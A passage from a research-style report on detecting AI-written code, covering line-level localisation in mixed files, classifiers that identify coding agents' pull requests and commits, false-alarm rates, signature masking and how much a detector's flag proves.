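Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that detection may still be possible when the total variation distance (TV) is small, because an analyst may have many samples from the same source. Each sample adds a little evidence, and the TV between whole collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as they grow. The number of independent samples needed for reliable detection grows at most in proportion to 1/TV². For a TV of 0.2, this is 25 times a constant that depends on the reliability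 required.

As with pooling fragments of a programmer's code, this works only if the samples share a source. Similar samples also add less evidence than independent ones, so twenty-five commits from one afternoon's work on a single feature may provide only as much evidence as a few independent samples. A longer sample can't make the best possible detector worse, but *Who Wrote This?* (2026) points out that the detector's error rate doesn't have to approach zero as the sample grows. Additional lines that a person and an agent would be equally likely to write provide no evidence.

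## Can a classifier say which lines of a file an AI wrote?

Most of the detectors described so far assign one label to a whole file or function. But an agent may add ten lines to a file that people have maintained for years. An auditor would want to know whether the file contains AI-written code and, if so, where.

### Why mixed files are harder

The human-written lines in a file dilute the evidence from the AI-written ones. Suppose an agent wrote 20 lines of a 200-line file, and the token score, which is higher for code more typical of AI, averages +0.30 on those lines and −0.10 on the rest (invented figures). If all the lines are equally long, the average for the file is −0.06, compared with −0.10 if a person had written everything. If the averages of human-written files commonly differ by more than 0.04, the file's average can't show that an agent wrote part of it.

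The AI part is also harder to recognise in itself, because a model that adds to a file tends to copy its naming and layout. If someone asked a model to add a function to the file containing `city_mean`, the hastily typed temperature function from the discussion of formatting, it might write this:

```python
def city_max(rows, city):
  vals = []

  for r in rows:
    if r['city']==city and r['temp']!='':
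      vals.append( float(r['temp']) )
  return max(vals)
```

The two-space indentation, the single quotes, the name `vals` and the stray spaces inside the brackets all come from the person's code. The person would probably have written almost the same function.

### Mixed files with known authors

To measure these effects, Xu and colleagues needed files in which they knew who had written every line. They had AI models change human files in three ways:

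- **Completion.** The model saw the beginning of a file and wrote the rest, so the AI part is a single passage at the end.
- **Gap filling.** The researchers removed between one and eight passages, and the model refilled the gaps.
- **Refactoring in place.** The model restructured parts of the file, which left many short AI passages with a median length of two lines.

For completions and refilled gaps, they chose the cuts so that the AI's share of the lines was spread evenly between 5% and 100%. They trained the detector on 1,582 of these files and their human originals, and used the refactored files only for testing. The median AI passage in training was 20 lines long. Refactored passages are much shorter, so they also test how well the detector works on short passages.

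### From token scores to blocks and lines

The simplest way to score a mixed file is to average its token scores, as Xu and colleagues do for whole files. At the block level, they cut the file into blocks of 8 or 16 lines and describe each block with 88 measurements, including the programming language, the average and spread of the block's token scores, and how those scores compare with neighbouring blocks and the rest of the file. The comparisons matter because some files are predictable throughout, whoever wrote them.

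A small neural network reads the blocks in order and estimates the probability that each contains AI code. It learns only from blocks written entirely by humans or entirely by AI, and uses mixed blocks as context. In the test, a block counts as AI if AI wrote any of its lines.

A separate network does the same for lines. It takes measurements for every token as input and averages its output over the tokens in each line. Averaging the block or line scores gives another score for the whole file.

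### Detecting that a file contains AI code

In this test, a file counts as AI-written if AI wrote any part of it. The threshold again flags 1% of human-written files. Macro F1 is on a scale from 0 to 100.

A detector that never flags anything gets zero for the AI half of macro F1 but does well on the human half. If there are equal numbers of human and AI files, its F1 for human files is 66.7, so its macro F1 is 33.3. This is the all-negative floor, and it rises when there are more human files than AI ones. A score means little unless it is well above the floor for its row. The block-level results here are for blocks of eight lines:

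| What the AI did | Floor | Token score | Block-level step | Recall, token score | Recall, block-level step |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrote the file from a specification | 33.3 | 89.1 | 86.3 | 79.4% | 74.0% |
| Rewrote a human file that it could see | 35.9 | 87.4 | 83.3 | 74.2% | 65.9% |
| Refactored parts of a human file | 36.4 | 63.1 | 62.9 | 31.3% | 30.9% |
| Completed a human file | 38.6 | 50.0 | 60.8 | 12.0% | 25.5% |
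| Filled gaps in a human file | 39.8 | 45.3 | 50.4 | 5.7% | 11.2% |

The token score caught about four in five files that AI wrote from a specification, but only about one in eight completions and one in eighteen files with refilled gaps. A conventional classifier, the language model with a classification layer, did worse on all three, catching 61.1% of the files written from a specification, 3.7% of the completions and 1.7% of the files with refilled gaps.

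When a model rewrites a whole file, its code is almost as easy to detect as code from a model that never saw the original. Detection gets much harder when some of the human code stays in the file.

Dilution can't be the only reason. Across the three kinds of mixed file, the token score caught only 27.0% of files that were at least 80% AI-written, even though these had little human code to dilute the evidence. One would expect this if the model was imitating the code around it.

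Xu and colleagues also tested what would happen if a detector knew exactly where to look. They scored only the AI-written lines of completed and gap-filled files, and compared them with the same range of lines in the human originals. The table gives the ROC AUC by the median length of the AI passages in a file:

| Length of AI passages | Average over the whole file | AI-written lines only |
|---|---:|---:|
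| Up to 4 lines | 0.510 | 0.560 |
| 5–9 lines | 0.561 | 0.654 |
| 10–24 lines | 0.630 | 0.771 |
| 25 lines or more | 0.775 | 0.888 |

Removing the dilution helps at every length, but the detector still does little better than guessing on passages of up to four lines. Such passages may be too short to show much style, as with short fragments by human programmers. The experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of imitation.

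The block-level step more than doubles recall on completions and nearly doubles it on refilled gaps, but performs somewhat worse on files that are entirely AI-written. It helps most when the AI wrote much of the file. The step raises recall from 27.0% to 48.0% on mixed files that are at least 80% AI-written, but only from 11.2% to 11.3% on those that are less than 20% AI-written. A large, established file in which an agent made small changes would usually fall into this last group.

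Blocks also fit short passages badly. In more than half of the refactored files, no eight-line block was entirely AI-written. The researchers considered dividing files by function, but this captured no more of the AI-written lines than the blocks did. This was partly because they had placed the gaps to reach a target share of AI lines, regardless of where functions began and ended. Agents often write whole functions, so dividing by function might work better on their code.

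### Locating the lines

The next table shows how well the line-level network picked out the AI-written lines within these files. The precision is calculated from the published F1 and recall. The last column shows the F1 from flagging every line as AI-written.

| What the AI did | AI share of lines | ROC AUC | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 if every line is flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
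| Completed the file | 51.9% | 0.927 | 80% | 91% | 85.2 | 68.3 |
| Filled gaps | 45.3% | 0.695 | 63% | 55% | 58.7 | 62.4 |
| Refactored parts | 33.4% | 0.599 | 39% | 61% | 48.0 | 50.1 |

The network locates completions well. Each file has only one boundary to find, and the lines after it usually provide plenty of evidence. The AI's part always comes last, but the block-level step seems to depend little on this, since removing information about position lowered its ROC AUC on completions by only 0.005.

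On the other two kinds of file, the network's F1 is lower than an auditor would get by flagging every line. Its ROC AUC is above 0.5, so it still does better than chance. But in refactored files, the AI wrote only 39% of the lines the network flags, compared with 33% of all lines.

### An outside benchmark

Patterson, Wang and Faulkner (2026), in *HybridCodeAuthorship*, built a benchmark for this task. They took 4,196 Python files from a collection published in 2019, before AI coding assistants were common. A language model replaced pieces of each file with comments describing what the code had done, then wrote new code from the comments. The researchers repeated this with three models and left about 10% of the files unchanged. They compared each result with the original, labelling the preserved lines human and the new ones AI. AI wrote 17% of the 2.8 million lines.

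Xu and colleagues tested their line-level network on this benchmark without retraining it. They report two results that seem to contradict each other, an F1 of 62.5, which looks respectable, and a ROC AUC of 0.589, which is not much better than guessing.

They computed the F1 of 62.5 over "attribution runs", which appear to be unbroken stretches of lines with the same author, rather than over individual lines. Human and AI runs alternate within a file, so AI wrote roughly half of the 229,158 runs despite writing only 17% of the lines. Flagging every run as AI-written would give an F1 of around 65. An F1 of 62.5 is therefore compatible with a poor ranking and is no evidence that the network can find the AI's lines.

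The poor ranking is probably due to how short the AI passages are. The median passage is two lines long in both the benchmark and the refactored files, and the ROC AUC was almost the same for both.

Xu and colleagues also point out that 62.5 is higher than the best line-level F1 in the benchmark's own paper, which is 56. But the 56 is only for files altered by one of the three models, and only for lines that Patterson and colleagues class as trivial, such as docstrings and brackets on their own line. The method that achieved it, AIGCode Detector, has an F1 of 46 on another subset, with a precision of 52 and a recall of 56. F1 can't be lower than both precision and recall if all three are calculated for the AI-written lines alone, so these figures are probably averages over human and AI lines. In that case, guessing would score about 50 or less.

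Xu and colleagues' comparison with the other detectors is also uneven, because those detectors' line-level F1 scores, at most 11.4, were measured at a threshold that flagged only 1% of human runs. At the same false-positive rate, the line-level network detected 10.6% of the AI runs and the CodeBERT detector 6.1%. CodeBERT had a higher ROC AUC than the line-level network, at 0.666.

Averaging the line scores over each file worked better than using them individually. The averages detected whether a file contained any AI code with a ROC AUC of 0.786, but recall was only 19.1% at a 1% false-positive rate.

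### False alarms in old code

In the 19,445 human files from before 2022, Xu and colleagues counted false alarms for blocks and lines as well as for whole files:

| Unit | Number checked | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Files, depending on the method | 19,445 | 0.55–0.81% |
| Blocks of 8 lines | 259,682 | 9.90% |
| Blocks of 16 lines | 134,703 | 8.89% |
| Lines | 1,955,822 | 17.33% |

The average file had about 100 lines, so in a file written entirely by a person, the detector would highlight about 17 lines as AI-written. One developer whom Exarhakos and colleagues interviewed wanted a history of AI use to show which sections to check more carefully. A reviewer who relied on these highlights would spend much of the extra checking time on human code. Xu and colleagues warn that showing the highlights to reviewers without separate calibration would present weak evidence "as if it were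 localized proof".

Part of the gap between files and lines comes from the thresholds. The file threshold was meant to flag 1% of human files, whereas the line threshold was chosen to maximize F1 on development files, many of which contained a lot of AI code. A stricter line threshold would cause fewer false alarms but miss more AI lines, and could miss most of them, judging by the 10.6% recall on the outside benchmark. Averaging also makes file scores more reliable, because high and low scores on individual lines tend to cancel out.

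False alarms are much more common in some programming languages. The method that averages 16-line blocks wrongly flagged 0.55% of files overall, but 2.21% of C files and 4.31% of Dart files. The line-based method wrongly flagged 3.29% of Objective-C files, compared with 0.81% overall. The Dart figure represents only about 11 of 255 files, but the C figure comes from 1,721 files.

The methods often disagree about which languages are difficult. The token score flagged only 0.41% of the C files and none of the Dart files. But every method flagged Objective-C and JavaScript at a higher rate than overall. An auditor could reduce the problem by using the project's old code to set a separate threshold for each language.

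### Lines that a person has edited

Suppose an agent writes the line `result = total / count`, and a person changes `result` to `mean`. Whether the line still counts as AI-written depends on the rule for assigning authorship. Xu and colleagues count a line as the AI's if it contains any AI-written character, so this one would be. Under a rule that credits whoever last changed a line, it would count as the person's.

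Labeling rules can also give different labels to lines that nobody edited. If a model refills a gap and reproduces one of the original lines exactly, Patterson and colleagues would label that line human, because they compare the two versions and the line is unchanged. Xu and colleagues would label it AI because it lies inside the refilled gap, though they acknowledge that such identical text adds errors to their labels.

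An agent's code often changes before it is merged. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, studied 567 pull requests from early 2025 that carried the phrase "Generated with Claude Code". Projects merged 475 of them, and 214 of those (45.1%) were revised before merging. In the median revised pull request, the later commits added and deleted 94% as many lines as the original submission.

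Watanabe and colleagues counted a pull request as revised if it had more than one commit, whoever made the later ones, so the 45.1% is not the share that people edited. Claude was a named co-author of 34.1% of the later commits, and at least one such commit appeared in 41.1% of the revised pull requests. The 45.1% also misses edits that a developer made before the first commit. Human pull requests had more than one commit almost as often (41.5%), so much of the revision is ordinary.

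Some of these edits change the features that a detector measures. In 23.4% of the revised pull requests, the later commits included style changes, such as correcting the formatting or renaming things to follow the project's conventions. The later commits included refactoring in 27.1%, and a pull request can count in both groups.

Editing continues after a pull request is merged. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) followed 508 files that agents had created in 100 popular repositories, for at least six months each. Human accounts made 83% of the 1,543 later commits to these files, and most commits changed only a small part of the file. The human share may be lower, because the researchers identified agents by their account names and would have missed an agent working under a developer's name. Agents also made 7% of the later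 commits to a matching set of files that people had created, so both sets contain a mix of human and agent edits.

The benchmarks from Xu et al. and Patterson et al. cover only one of those directions, in which AI models change human files. Neither tests AI-written lines that a person later edited, so the results don't show how a detector would label the agent's line after someone renamed `result`.

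People can also shape an agent's code without editing it. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study of agent pull requests in which developers more often guided the agent or enforced project conventions than changed the code themselves. If a reviewer asks for shorter names and the agent rewrites the function, the agent has still written every character, but in a style the reviewer chose.

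## Can a classifier find an agent's commits in a real repository?

A classifier can examine the commit message and the pull request's description as well as the code. Agents often write this text themselves, so it might reveal agent work that the code does not.

### Telling agents apart

*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) tested whether a classifier could identify which of five agents created a pull request. The data were 33,580 pull requests from AIDev, a public dataset of agents' work on GitHub. The XGBoost classifier used 41 measurements of the commit messages, the description, the shape of the change, the added code and the time of submission. Its F1 score was 97.2%.

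The overall F1 score is an average weighted by the number of pull requests, and OpenAI's Codex made 64.9% of them. The classifier did almost perfectly on Codex and Copilot. Claude Code made only 458 pull requests, and the classifier recognised 57% of them. If all five agents count equally, the average F1 is about 89%.

The experiment included no human-written pull requests, so it could not show how often the classifier would mistake a person's work for an agent's. It also left the agents' signatures in place. The most influential measurement was the share of commit messages with more than one line. A signature can raise this share regardless of writing habits, because it takes up its own line. When Ghaleb removed such marks in a later paper, the multi-line share fell from 84% to 28% for Devin and from 55% to 2% for Copilot.

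### Separating agents from people

The later paper, *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026), describes a classifier that removes these marks before measuring anything. It deletes signature lines, standard templates and links to the tools' websites. It also deletes the tools' names wherever they appear, so "cursor" is removed even when it means a database cursor. It then converts each pull request's text and added code into embeddings, and learns to place pull requests by the same agent close together. It assigns a new pull request to the agent whose average position is nearest.

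AgenTag still named the right agent with a weighted F1 of 0.96. Ghaleb also collected the commits of about 6,400 pull requests that AIDev labels as human, and tested whether the classifier could separate them from the agents' work. The table gives the F1 scores on balanced samples, in which no agent or class dominates:

| Evidence | Naming the agent | AI or human |
|---|---:|---:|
| Title and description | 0.83 | 0.85 |
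| Title, description and commit messages | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Added code | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Combined evidence | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Ghaleb tried four ways of representing the code, and none improved much on the text alone. However, the three encoders read only the first 4,000 characters of added code, and Ghaleb did not fine-tune them for the task, so a better code detector might find more.

The classifier could tell AI pull requests from human ones partly because they came from different repositories, with the human ones coming from more popular projects. When Ghaleb matched the projects by popularity, F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.86. In a stricter test, Ghaleb used only projects that had both kinds of pull request, and trained and tested the classifier on different projects. With titles and descriptions alone, F1 was 0.81 in this test, compared with 0.85 without these restrictions.

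AgenTag can also flag work by an agent that wasn't in its training data. Ghaleb left out each agent in turn and measured how well the classifier separated that agent's pull requests from those of the other four. The average ROC AUC was 0.84. This test also had no human pull requests, so it doesn't show whether the classifier can tell a new agent's work from a person's.

Claude Code was again the hardest agent to recognise. Using text alone, AgenTag had an F1 of 0.72 for Claude Code when its identifying marks were left in and 0.45 when they were removed. The AIDev dataset labels pull requests as Claude Code's by their signature, so a classifier with access to the signature is partly relying on the same evidence that was used to assign the label.

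### A test on individual commits

Horikawa and colleagues set a harder task that is closer to an audit. They collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 established GitHub repositories, from three periods between 2020 and August 2026. In the latest period, from June 2025, they looked for commits by Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google's Jules. They labelled a commit as an agent's if it came from the agent's account or, for Claude Code, named Claude as a co-author. They compared these with commits from the same repositories and period that had no recognised AI signature and did not come from an ordinary bot.

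They then masked the signatures by deleting lines that revealed an agent and replacing any remaining tool names with a placeholder. They tested each detector on repositories absent from its training data and kept the real proportions of human and agent commits instead of balancing the sample. Of the 2,704,768 commits in the main test, 5.9% were labeled as agent-made.

One detector used XGBoost with 32 measurements of the message, the changed files and the added code. The others used TF-IDF, which represents a text by its token frequencies and gives more weight to tokens that are rare elsewhere. For each detector, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on separate validation data:

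| Detector | ROC AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| XGBoost, 32 measurements | 0.792 | 0.184 | 0.473 |
| TF-IDF, message and code change | 0.859 | 0.332 | 0.497 |
| TF-IDF, message only | 0.859 | 0.320 | 0.534 |
| TF-IDF, code change only | 0.716 | 0.146 | 0.388 |

The best precision was 0.332, so about two in three flagged commits were labeled human. The detector also missed half of the agents' commits. Adding the code change to the commit message did not improve the ROC AUC.

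On a balanced sample of 4,000 commits, OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, a more capable general-purpose model, did only slightly better than the XGBoost detector. It had a ROC AUC of 0.802 after seeing 16 labelled examples, compared with 0.783 for XGBoost. A simple classifier trained on CodeBERT embeddings did best, scoring 0.852 from the commit message alone, but it scored only 0.589 from the code change alone.

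The researchers also considered a reviewer who has time to read only the 1% of commits with the highest XGBoost scores. Among these, the precision was 0.316 and the recall 0.053. The reviewer would read about 27,000 commits and find about 8,500 by agents, compared with 1,600 in a random selection of the same size. This would save time for someone who wants examples of agent work, but about 95% of the agents' commits would remain unread. Even a perfect ranking would leave most of them unread, because 1% of all commits can't include more than about 17% of the agents' commits.

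### What the detectors respond to

To find out what distinguishes agents' commits, Horikawa and colleagues compared agent and human commits within each repository. They report an effect size called Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random agent commit has a higher value than a random human one, minus the chance that it has a lower value. If ties count as half, then

chance that the agent's value is higher = (1 + δ) / 2

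This equals the ROC AUC of a detector that uses only that one measurement. Converted in this way, the figures for the typical repository are:

| Measurement | Claude Code | Copilot | Cursor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Words in the message | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Changed lines per file | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Distinct tokens in the added code | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Identifiers in the added code | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
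| Variation in indentation | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Share of names in camelCase | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

Commit message length is by far the best clue. In the typical repository, the median Claude Code message has 73 words, compared with 10 for a human message. The differences in code are much smaller, and some reflect the amount of code rather than its style, since a longer change usually contains more distinct tokens and identifiers. Indentation and naming, two classic stylometric features, hardly differ.

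The trained detector followed the same pattern. Removing the message measurements lowered the XGBoost detector's ROC AUC from 0.792 to 0.645, while removing any other group made little difference. Adding all the measurements of code style and vocabulary to the rest raised the AUC by only 0.013. A detector that used only the number of words in the message, changed lines and changed files scored 0.789, nearly as high as the one with 32 measurements.

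### Comparing commits of similar size

A detector that gives high scores to long messages and large changes will rank many agent commits correctly, but it will also give a high score to a person who explains a large change carefully. Horikawa and colleagues therefore tested how much of the signal remains when the commits being compared are of similar size:

1. They took the scores that the detector had already given to commits in unfamiliar repositories, without retraining it.
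2. For each agent commit, they looked for a human commit from the same repository and month, in the same programming language.
3. They required both commits to fall within the same range for message length, changed lines and changed files. The ranges for message length were no words, 1–10, 11–50, 51–200 and more than 200. For changed lines, they were none, 1–10, 11–100, 101–1,000 and more than 1,000, and for files, none, one, 2–5, 6–20 and more than 20.
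4. They calculated the ROC AUC on the matched pairs only.

For example, they could match a Claude Code commit with a 73-word message and 60 changed lines in three files to a human commit with a 55-word message and 30 changed lines in two files. A typical human commit has a ten-word message, which is too short to match.

The ROC AUC fell sharply:

| Detector and test | Claude Code | Copilot |
|---|---:|---:|
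| XGBoost, all commits | 0.786 | 0.824 |
| XGBoost, matched pairs | 0.543 | 0.692 |
| TF-IDF on message and code change, matched pairs | 0.600 | 0.737 |
| TF-IDF on code change only, matched pairs | 0.533 | 0.545 |

The XGBoost detector did little better than guessing at Claude Code's commits once the commits were of similar size. Copilot was easier to recognise, but mainly from its commit messages, because the code change alone was again almost useless.

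An auditor can still legitimately use message length as evidence, because Claude Code writes longer messages than most people. Matching shows how the detector would perform on people who write long messages, who are the most likely to be falsely accused. The result may also understate what a classifier could learn from the rest of the commit, because this detector had learned to rely on size, and one trained on matched pairs would have to rely on other features.

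Masking can miss routine lines that effectively identify Copilot without naming an AI. In the researchers' sample, 85% of Copilot's messages had a co-author line, compared with 6% of human messages. Copilot also often includes a line reading "Initial plan". When the researchers left these lines in the text, the TF-IDF detector's ROC AUC on matched Copilot pairs rose from 0.737 to 0.907.

### New agents and later months

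An auditor will also encounter agents that were not in the detector's training data. To simulate this, Horikawa and colleagues left out one agent at a time, along with every repository in which it appeared. For Claude Code, the XGBoost detector had a ROC AUC of 0.702. TF-IDF had only 0.524, so vocabulary from the other agents was almost no help. For Copilot, XGBoost had 0.706 and TF-IDF had 0.630.

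The threshold carried over even less well than the ranking. The researchers chose it using only the familiar agents, as an auditor would have to. At that threshold, the XGBoost detector caught 0.5% of Claude Code's commits, with 6.9% precision. Agents made 6.0% of the commits in this test, so flagging commits at random would have been almost as precise.

For Cursor, Devin and Jules, the XGBoost detector scored about 0.9 or higher even without training on their commits. But Devin had only 75 commits and Jules 313, and the training data for these tests came mostly from Claude Code. Horikawa and colleagues suspect the detector was partly recognising long messages. Precision was also below 7% for every unseen agent, because the agent's commits were rare among the human ones.

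Familiar agents also change over time. The researchers trained the XGBoost detector on commits from June 2025 and applied it to each of the following 14 months without updating it. For Copilot, the ROC AUC fell from 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 in May 2026, then rose to 0.78 in August. A temporary decline in Copilot's routine text is a likelier cause than an outdated detector, whose performance wouldn't recover like this. The share of Copilot's messages with an "Initial plan" line dropped from 26.3% in February 2026 to 8.8% in April, and later recovered. The XGBoost detector doesn't use the wording of these lines, but they can make a message longer.

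If an auditor had used this detector to track Copilot's activity, its results could have shown a fall and a recovery that never happened.

For Claude Code, the ranking was steadier, with a ROC AUC between 0.67 and 0.78, but at the fixed threshold the classifier caught at most 9.1% of its commits in any month. Training on all the data up to July 2026 raised the ROC AUC for August from 0.705 to 0.752 and recall from 7.5% to 18.5%. The ROC AUC for TF-IDF rose more, from 0.631 to 0.801. Regular retraining is therefore worthwhile for Claude Code, although it had no clear benefit for Copilot.

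### Human commits are changing too

Human commits are becoming more like those of agents. Across all the repositories Horikawa and colleagues studied, the median human commit message grew from seven words in 2020–21 to eight in 2023–24 and nine in 2025–26. The median number of changed lines was 16 in both earlier periods and 21 in the latest. These increases are small but occurred in most of the repositories.

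This creates a problem for an auditor who uses old commits as a sample of human work. Commits from before AI assistants have reliable labels, but they differ from what people write now. The detector's ROC AUC was 0.841 when the human commits came from 2023–24, but 0.792 when they came from the same period as the agents' commits. A detector tested only on old human commits will therefore look better than it is. A threshold set on those old commits may also flag more of today's programmers than expected.

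Agents that left no signature may account for some of the apparent change in human commits. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) compares projects created after August 2025 with older ones. Commits with an AI signature added a median of 42 lines in the new projects and 30 in the old. For commits labelled human, the medians were 29 and 10. The researchers consider it implausible that people have become so much more productive, and think many of the commits labelled human are undetected agent work. Young projects may also have larger commits than mature ones, which would explain part of the difference.

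### Why the results look so different

Much of the gap between AgenTag's F1 of 0.89 and Horikawa and colleagues' precision of 0.332 comes from how the researchers tested their detectors.

AgenTag's test had equal numbers of AI and human pull requests. When Horikawa and colleagues tested their detectors on a balanced sample of commits, the best weighted F1 was 0.780, which they note is close to the 0.769 AgenTag achieved using only the commit messages of pull requests. At the real proportion, with far more human commits than agent commits, the same detector's precision was 0.169.

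Weighted F1 hides poor performance on the agent's commits because it gives most weight to the larger class. About 94% of the commits are human, so a detector that never flagged anything would have a weighted F1 of about 0.91. The best detector scored only slightly higher on the full set of commits, at 0.919.

A pull request also contains more evidence than a commit. Its title and description were the most useful single source for separating AI from human work, and AgenTag scored much higher with them than with commit messages alone. An auditor who has the original pull requests should use them. But some commits enter a project without a pull request, and a label on a pull request doesn't identify who wrote each commit in it.

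AgenTag's 0.84 measures how well it tells an unseen agent from familiar ones, whereas the 0.702 for Claude Code measures how well an unseen agent can be told from people. An auditor who doesn't know whether an agent was involved needs the second kind of test.

The studies use different classifiers, agents and units of analysis, but in each, text was much more useful than code, and Claude Code was hard to recognise without its signature.

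### What labels from signatures can't test

Ghaleb, like Horikawa and colleagues, relied on signatures or accounts for labels. These labels seem accurate when they indicate that an agent was involved. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* inspected 500 commits labelled this way and confirmed all of them. Contributions without a signature are harder to label.

Masking hides the signature from the detector, but the commits still come from people who left it on. People who turn it off may work differently, for example by writing their own commit messages, asking for shorter ones or editing the code more heavily. Any of these habits would remove evidence the detectors rely on. A detector could therefore recognise most masked commits and still miss most undisclosed agent work. Horikawa and colleagues acknowledge that detecting masked commits isn't the same task as detecting undisclosed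 use.

The human label is also unreliable. Ghaleb found explicit signs of AI use in 334 (5.0%) of the 6,618 pull requests labeled as human in AIDev. Of the pull requests in this group that the classifier scored as at least 90% likely to be AI-written, 39.1% had such signs, although the signs were not part of the classifier's input. Some of its apparent false alarms were therefore correct detections.

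Horikawa and colleagues would have excluded commits they recognised as an agent's, but agents often leave no sign. Khosravani and Mockus compared AIDev's 814,522 Codex pull requests with their own search of commit histories, which found only 843 Codex commits. They attribute the difference to projects that squash Codex's pull requests when merging them, which removes the agent's name from the commit record. Horikawa and colleagues left Codex out of their study because they couldn't identify its commits, so any unsigned Codex commits in their 1,226 repositories would count as human.

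Agent commits mislabelled as human could make the best detector's true precision much higher than its measured 33%. It flagged about 240,000 commits, of which about 80,000 had an agent label. Suppose agents made 5% of the 2.5 million commits labelled human, a figure invented for illustration. If the detector caught these as often as it caught commits with an agent label, about 63,000 of its apparent false alarms would be correct, and its true precision would be about 60%. If it flagged them only as often as other commits labelled human, its precision would be about 37%. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Mislabelled commits in the training data may also make the detector worse, because it could learn to classify agent work as human.

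Mislabelled commits may also have affected the matched pairs. The researchers matched Claude Code commits that had long messages with human-labelled commits that had similarly long ones. Undisclosed agent work is probably more common among human-labelled commits with long messages, so part of the fall to 0.543 could come from comparing agent commits with other agent commits.

*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon et al., 2026) reports that more than 40% of projects with other traces of an agent have no traces in their commits. Some of these projects may have set up an agent and never used it. Others may use one constantly without crediting it in their commits. The repository alone isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

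To test detection of undisclosed use, researchers need to know who made each commit without relying on its signature. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a project where this is known, a computer-checked proof of a theorem in quantum computing. Agents wrote all 126,367 lines of the finished code. Researchers could use the project to measure how many agent commits a detector misses, but not how often it wrongly flags human commits, because there is no human code. Proofs are also unlike most software, so the results may not apply to other repositories.

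Recorded work sessions would be more broadly useful. SWE-chat, a dataset described in *Between the Commits* (2026), links transcripts of AI sessions to commits in 205 real repositories. Its coverage is limited so far. The median number of sessions per repository is eight, and 57.1% of the repositories have no AI-authored commits.

Maintainers' judgements are not good labels for training a detector. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers gave no explanation for most of the pull requests they closed and marked as AI "slop", and that for some others their only stated reason was that the work looked AI-generated. A detector trained on these decisions would learn to flag the work maintainers suspect, which may differ from the work agents wrote.

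### Little signal in the code, even before reformatting

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, found similarly small differences in code without using commit signatures. They searched GitHub for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and worked out which function or file each comment referred to. They matched this code with code of similar length, in the same language and repository, written before the project's first known use of AI. This gave them 36,855 functions and other short pieces of AI code, and 7,471 whole files, each with at least one human counterpart.

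The differences were small or absent across dozens of measures of length, vocabulary and structure. AI-written files had more comments and less code duplicated from other files. The researchers suggest that developers revise AI code until it fits the project, which would make it less distinctive than the raw output examined in laboratory studies. Their labels cover only people who admitted using AI, a weakness similar to that of signatures. The researchers also compared one measure at a time, and a classifier might do better by combining many small differences.

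Xu and colleagues' token score did much better without any commit message, but mainly on files that AI had written in full. It detected far fewer files when AI had only completed them or filled gaps, which is closer to what an agent does in an existing repository. In Horikawa and colleagues' data, the median commit changed 60 lines for Claude Code and 26 for Copilot.

Nobody has reported how the token score performs on the commits Horikawa and colleagues studied. Their code detectors used token frequencies, simple measurements or CodeBERT embeddings without fine-tuning, so a specialised detector might exceed the ROC AUC of 0.716 on the same code.

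Reformatting is a minor concern, however, for the detectors tested so far. The XGBoost detector hardly uses the code itself. All the measurements of code style and vocabulary together added only 0.013 to its ROC AUC, so if a formatter removed all of these signals, a retrained detector would perform almost as well as before.

The commit message is easier to change than the code. Restructuring a program risks breaking it, but a developer can replace a 73-word message with "fix login bug" in a few seconds without affecting the software. Ghaleb notes that a user could also put an instruction in a project file telling the agent to write in a plain, human-like style. People might do this simply because they prefer short messages. None of these studies tested how such changes affect detection.

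A message can also mislead an auditor in the other direction. A programmer may write a change by hand and then ask an AI model to describe it. A detector that relies mainly on the message could flag the commit as an agent's work because the message is long and well organised, even though a human wrote all the code.

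## How much does a flag, or a clean result, prove?

In Horikawa and colleagues' test, about two in three commits that the best detector flagged were labeled human. That is partly because of the detector's errors and partly because agents made only 5.9% of the commits. In a project where agents do most of the work, a detector with the same error rates would be right about almost every commit it flagged, but it would also miss thousands of agent commits.

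### From error rates to precision

Let r be the recall, f the false-positive rate and s the agent share. Agent-made commits that the detector flags are a fraction r × s of all commits, and human-written commits that it flags are a fraction f × (1 − s). Precision is the agent-made part of the total, which is an application of Bayes' rule:

precision = r s / (r s + f (1 − s))

Rearranging the formula gives the false-positive rate of the best commit detector, which had a recall of 0.497 and a precision of 0.332 at an agent share of 0.059:

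f = (0.497 × 0.059 × 0.668) / (0.332 × 0.941) ≈ 0.063

So the detector flags about half of the agents' commits and about one in sixteen human ones.

Bayes' rule is easier to use with odds, the probability that an agent made a commit divided by the probability that a person did. A flag multiplies these odds by r / f, which is 0.497 / 0.063, or about 7.9. A clean result, meaning no flag, multiplies them by (1 − r) / (1 − f), or about 0.54. These multipliers measure the strength of the evidence and don't depend on the agent share.

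When 5.9% of commits are AI-written, the odds that a given commit is AI-written are about 1 to 16 before testing. A flag raises those odds to about 1 to 2, equivalent to the 33% precision. A clean result lowers them to about 1 to 30, or a 3.3% probability.

Undisclosed agent work would make the multiplier of 7.9 too low. If agents made 5% of the commits labelled human, and the detector caught those as often as it catches signed agent commits, the multiplier would be about 12.

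### When agents make most of the commits

Suppose that agents made 75% of a project's commits, and that the detector's error rates stayed the same. Both are assumptions. Out of 10,000 commits, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent-made | 3,728 | 3,772 | 7,500 |
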